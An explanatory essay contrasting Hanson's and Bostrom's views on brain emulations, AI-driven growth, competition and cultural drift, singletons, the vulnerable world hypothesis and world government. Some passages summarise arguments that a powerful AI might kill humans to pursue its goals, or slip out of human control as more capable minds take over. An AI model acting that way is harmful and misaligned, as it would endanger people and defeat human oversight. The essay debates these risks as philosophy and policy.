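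Hanson has the better evidence about human workers, but an em's owner could try a thousand treatments on the same em and keep only the one that worked best, which no slaveholder could do with a person. Low wages do not remove the incentive to do this, because an owner who gets twice as much work from the same hardware still makes more money.

Hanson and Caplan also differ about what a good future would contain. In a second post for Econlib (2016), Caplan published Hanson's scores for several futures on a scale from 0 to 10. Hanson gave a 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they died out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em era, and a 4.9 to reaching it but losing all biological humans a year later. Caplan was appalled that extinction lowered the score by only 0.1. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm when the scale covers the value of the entire future. His scores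 make sense only if ems have experiences that matter, which Caplan doubts.

### After AI came first

Alexander thought in 2016 that Hanson was wrong to expect ems before human-level AI. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, and he concluded that the rest could take centuries. Alexander complained that Hanson's estimate of about a century for ems relied on a few enthusiasts. He also noted that engineers usually build a machine that does a job long before they can copy the animal that does it, as they did when they built aeroplanes that flew without flapping their wings.

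AI has since moved far ahead of brain emulation. In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, and the shortage of such data holds the field back more than hardware or algorithms do. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, may be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

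Wiring diagrams alone are very expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. At the same cost per neuron, checking a human brain would cost roughly $9–26 trillion, so human emulation would require much better automation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away. AI that could check the tracing might make emulation possible sooner, but AI would then have already changed the world before ems arrived.

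Hanson's argument about wages does not depend on this order. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he listed low wages and fast growth among the conclusions that hold whatever ems' personalities are like. The same reasoning applies to any software that can fully replace a worker and that owners can copy cheaply. Hanson now discusses ems and human-level AI together as digital minds. He expects either kind to produce much faster growth if people let them multiply freely, though he doubts that either will arrive soon.

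The income would go to different people, however. Ems receive wages, and Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income in the em era than they do today. An AI model usually isn't paid, so the income from its work goes to whoever owns the model and the chips. If only a few companies have a good enough model, they can also charge well above its running costs, at least until competitors catch up.

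Much of the rest of the book depends on the workers being copies of particular people whom nobody can redesign, whereas AI developers retrain and replace their models all the time. Running many copies of a model for short tasks resembles Hanson's use of spurs, but that similarity doesn't suggest that these models will form clans, marry or keep a religion. Hanson argues that ems would enjoy their lives because they are human minds, so we can't use his argument to decide whether an AI system has a life to enjoy. Bostrom's fear of a rich world with nobody conscious in it applies more directly to AI, which does not start from a conscious human mind.

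Hanson's hope that humans would keep their property also weakens. Ems would remember being human, have ties to living people and expect to retire themselves, which gives them reasons to leave other retirees alone. AI systems might not share those reasons, so the safety of human savings would depend much more on how developers train the systems and who controls them.

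## Competition, changing values and world government

### What a good singleton could prevent

Hanson's hopes for digital minds depend on competition leaving them with lives worth living. Long before *The Age of Em*, Bostrom argued that nobody should count on this, and that if competition led to a bad outcome, only a singleton could correct it.

In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom listed four problems that a good singleton could solve and a divided world might not. It could stop arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space that uses up much of what the colonists find. If it existed before any state or small group gained a decisive technological lead, it could share the benefits more equally. It could also steer evolution away from lives that nobody would want.

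The note's argument about space relied on Hanson's model of rival colonists. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) considered colonists who settle around a star, then launch "seeds" towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only the settlers who keep up the highest average speed will stay near the frontier. Even a group that spreads just 1% faster than another will be 100 light years ahead by the time the slower group has covered 10,000. Selection therefore favours settlers who put resources into the next launch that they could have used to live well.

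How much competition changes the settlers depends on the length of each journey. *Space races*, a later paper from Bostrom's institute, notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work on. If probes can cross very long distances using limited resources, selection has few generations to work on. Hanson did not treat the waste as inevitable. He wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era (Hanson 2008). He therefore agrees with Bostrom about what coordination could achieve, but they disagree about whether it is worth the danger.

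### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could steer evolution

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applied similar reasoning to minds. One of its two scenarios is an early version of the rich world with nobody conscious in it. In the other, people stay conscious but lose most of what makes life enjoyable. Humour, love, games, art and friendship came from tendencies that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that those tendencies would keep helping. The fittest workers might be those who did nothing but dull, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

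Playful behaviour might survive as a signal. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to survive despite the burden, and wit or music may similarly signal fitness in people. But digital minds need not reproduce sexually, and an auditor might make such displays unnecessary by inspecting a mind directly and certifying its abilities. Some burdensome signals, such as gang violence, are also not worth keeping.

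Bostrom argued that past progress is a poor reason to dismiss either scenario, though he did not claim that either was likely. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to study the question would live on a planet where life had survived.

He considered two remedies. One was to stop ruthless competitors from appearing. But some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and preventing new ones from arising might require a society in which nobody could experiment. The other was to change the incentives. A government could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that kept their human qualities.

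A state that did this would grow more slowly than a rival that did not, so selection would then act between states. If the policy lengthened a state's doubling time from one month, as in Hanson's em economy, to a month and a half, a state that started out equal to its rival would be half the rival's size after three months. States that foresaw this might drop the policy before they had fallen behind. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could sustain it.

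This step depends on richer powers eventually pushing out poorer ones. If defence took far fewer resources than attack, a slow-growing state could keep its territory and way of life. Bostrom allowed for a similar outcome, in which secure property rights might let people who valued good lives survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank. He still called that a disaster, because others would take resources that could have supported many more good lives. But it is very different from extinction, and how bad it seems depends on how much weight we give to people who never come to exist.

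Bostrom also acknowledged the dangers of a singleton. When a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their technology or show its people a better way to live. None of this can happen to a singleton, so a bad one ruins a whole civilisation. A singleton might also waste resources on extra bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force could start a war between major powers, though he thought trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. He ended the 2004 paper by warning that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. A good singleton could reduce these risks by keeping many different societies within it, but a bad one would have little reason to do so.

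### Hanson on changing values

Bostrom wants to protect what we now value for a very long time, but Hanson doubts that this is possible. Commenting in 2024 on Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hanson found it hard to care how people like Bostrom would spend eternity with total peace, vast wealth and obedient AI. He thought such people were unlikely to keep control of a world full of far more capable creatures, and was more interested in what those creatures would do. He also expected the values of anyone living then to differ greatly from those of a present-day Western academic. The book has little to offer people who want honour, conquest or countless descendants, as many people in the past did.

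In *Regulating Infinity* (2014), Hanson described the usual fear of a local AI explosion as a fear of faster growth combined with more changeable values. Both are matters of degree, and human descendants could have them too.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) developed this into an objection to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson summarises the book, a mind's training reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances, just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. On this account, we therefore can't predict what a powerful AI will want, and it could achieve most of the things it might want by killing us.

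Hanson thinks this argument proves too much. Culture and selection will change our descendants as well, so the same reasoning would require us to prevent any large, changed generation from existing. He also doubts that we can learn nothing from training, that joy is rare among possible minds, and that people can influence an AI only at the start. People might have a long time to watch how it behaves and reward what they like.

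Some people told Hanson that AI is different because its values could change much faster. He answered that what matters is how much the creatures experience, not how many calendar years pass. But calendar years matter to the people living through them. If values changed as much in five years as they once did in five hundred, most people alive at the start would still be alive at the end, and would depend on the restraint of minds they no longer understood. Human descendants also inherit human brains, and Hanson relies on this when he predicts that ems will stay recognisably human. His comparison shows that unpredictable change does not by itself prove disaster, but it doesn't show that AI is as safe as a new generation of people.

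### Too much selection or too little

Hanson has since come to think that human values are already changing for the worse. He calls this *cultural drift*, meaning that cultures change in maladaptive ways because selection among them has become too weak.

*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* distinguishes norms and status markers from songs and technology. One person can try a new tool while the neighbours keep the old one, so tools improve through competition inside a culture. People who deal with one another find it much harder to follow different norms, so better norms spread mainly when the cultures that hold them grow and others shrink. Centuries ago, cultures differed more from one another, and poverty, disease and war put them under strong pressure. Today's cultures are more alike, face less pressure and change faster from within.

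Hanson sees falling fertility as one apparent result. In standard growth models, fewer people produce fewer new ideas, so a falling population eventually brings innovation close to a halt. He estimates that the world has a little over half a century's worth of progress left, measured at earlier rates. He calls the wider diagnosis plausible but not obvious, which seems right. Low fertility is evidence that some modern norms reduce the number of people who hold them, but it is much weaker evidence that norms in general are getting worse.

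Human-level AI or ems could replace the missing people. They are less certain to escape drift, since they would take their first values from us. Hanson expects selection among them to be strong, because near-subsistence wages would again expose them to poverty and war. They might form more varied cultures during the transition, but easy communication would push them towards a single culture.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson became "a bit more optimistic". He thinks most people resist giving capitalism more control over human life but mind less about letting it control AIs. Market competition could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. He thinks this could fail because people might love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws binding AIs to human values.

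Bostrom fears that selection will remove what we value. In his 2004 paper, he gives laws against AI with goals hostile to human values as an example of a sensible precaution. Hanson, who fears the effects of too little selection, sees a drawback in such laws because an AI tied to human culture would drift along with it.

Bostrom and Hanson both draw on the fact that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom sees this as a temporary escape from evolution and one reason why average incomes have risen. He expected it to end if cultures that favour large families spread, and gave the example of the Hutterites, a religious group whose women had nine children on average. Hanson sees low birth rates as a sign that our culture is failing.

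But being adaptive is not the same as being good. Bostrom's example is a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call the result an improvement. Readers of Hanson's post on AI and drift raised a similar objection. One asked why we should want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. Another pointed out that "adaptive" could mean that a culture spreads, that its members have more children, or that an AI earns more for its owner. These can conflict, and the same reader argued that capitalism has lowered birth rates.

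Hanson is right that a culture has to survive to preserve anything. But this justifies only as much selection as a civilisation needs to keep going, not as much as the market can supply. It also does not show that the surviving AIs would be good for people.

The effects of competition among AI systems depend largely on who selects them. In the discussion of Hanson's 2025 review, one reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders made most dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced, and developers and customers likewise decide which AI systems spread. Such selection could benefit people as long as they control it. But if AI systems came to trade mainly with one another, a system could be very profitable without being useful to humans.

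### How vulnerable is the world?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck, and says that a technology can't be uninvented.

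His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to ban physics research, but others would rediscover the method. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably not before somebody had destroyed several cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

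Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will very probably bring devastation to a world still in the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

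Full protection against easy weapons of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which might have to be in place before anyone invented the weapon. Bostrom also suggested narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Some dangers require only better policing and others only stronger global governance, so the hypothesis could be true even if some black balls did not require a singleton.

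In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson questioned whether small groups were becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He later added a comment from Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg wrote that assault rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

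This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which could come from a single discovery with no trend before it. Hanson's worry about method is harder to answer. He warned that extreme cases make bad law, and that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more governance against unlikely disasters that governance would cause. He preferred to improve the quality of governance first.

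### The risk of a single point of failure

In another 2018 post, Hanson described one such disaster by comparing a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. That person needs about a thousand safe months in a row to live 83 years, and a civilisation needs a far longer run of safe choices to last trillions of years.

The effect of dividing power depends on how far the effects of a fatal choice can spread. Suppose there are ten powers, each with a 0.1% chance of making a fatal choice in any period, and that a world government would have the same chance.

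| Arrangement | Risk to everyone per period | Chance of surviving 1,000 periods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten powers, any one of which can destroy everyone | about 1% | about 0.005% |
| One world government | 0.1% | 37% |
| Ten powers, with disaster only if all ten fail independently | 10^-30 | almost 100% |

Uniting the powers makes the world about ten times safer in each period if any one of them can destroy everyone, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world, but it removes nearly all of the protection Hanson values if each can destroy only itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much weapons can destroy, and new technology could change whether uniting is safer.

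The figure of 10^-30 is not reassuring, because it holds only if the ten failures are independent. Suppose a single cause, such as a pandemic or a shared ideology, also has a 0.01% chance per period of ruining all ten powers. That cause would account for almost all the risk, and the chance of surviving 1,000 periods would fall to 90%, which is still much better than 37%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the ten powers fight one another.

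The 0.1% figure for a world government is only an assumption. A government without enemies might keep fewer weapons, and its constitution could require several votes, years apart, before any irreversible act. But nobody outside the government could stop it.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that countries may fail in the same way even without a world government, because their officials and experts increasingly belong to one community and are reluctant to depart from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power. Having many countries offers less protection against such failures when they all follow the same policies.

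The post adds slow decay to the dangers of central control. Large software systems become so interdependent that they get harder and harder to change, until someone replaces them. Legal systems grow tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Biospheres and competitive industries keep innovating, because new species and firms replace those that fail. A world government that decayed would have no neighbour to take over from it. Hanson leaves open whether such a government would decay like the first group or keep innovating like the second, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to save it.

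Hanson still thinks a world government is fairly likely eventually, partly because people seem so eager to decide their future together. He once took some comfort from expecting it to be too incompetent to last. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that it could become competent enough through futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose goals and use betting markets to select the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks a large regional futarchy with a suitable long-term goal might save civilisation from collapse and help it expand to the stars. But if a world futarchy's goals were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might suppress every rival while its population lived comfortably and shrank towards extinction.

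Hanson also fears that a world government would forbid space colonisation. Bostrom suggested in 2004 that a singleton could postpone wide colonisation until it knew how to keep distant settlers loyal to its basic laws. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) attacked a related proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend centuries or longer working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible.

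### Bostrom's recent proposal

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a system much closer to the present order, in which one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human mental work). Investors from many countries could own shares, governments would set safety rules, and states would add international agreements as far as these proved desirable and feasible. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and offers it tentatively, for comparison with other options.

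The proposal addresses extreme inequality, one of the problems from 2005, by spreading ownership, whereas the earlier note had suggested creating a singleton in advance. This brings Bostrom nearer to Hanson, who also relies on property rights to give ordinary people a share of the wealth that machines produce. The model does not lean towards a singleton, but it does not rule one out. If only one company took part and it gained a decisive strategic advantage, the shareholders would be paid only if that company, or the government supervising it, chose to honour their claims.
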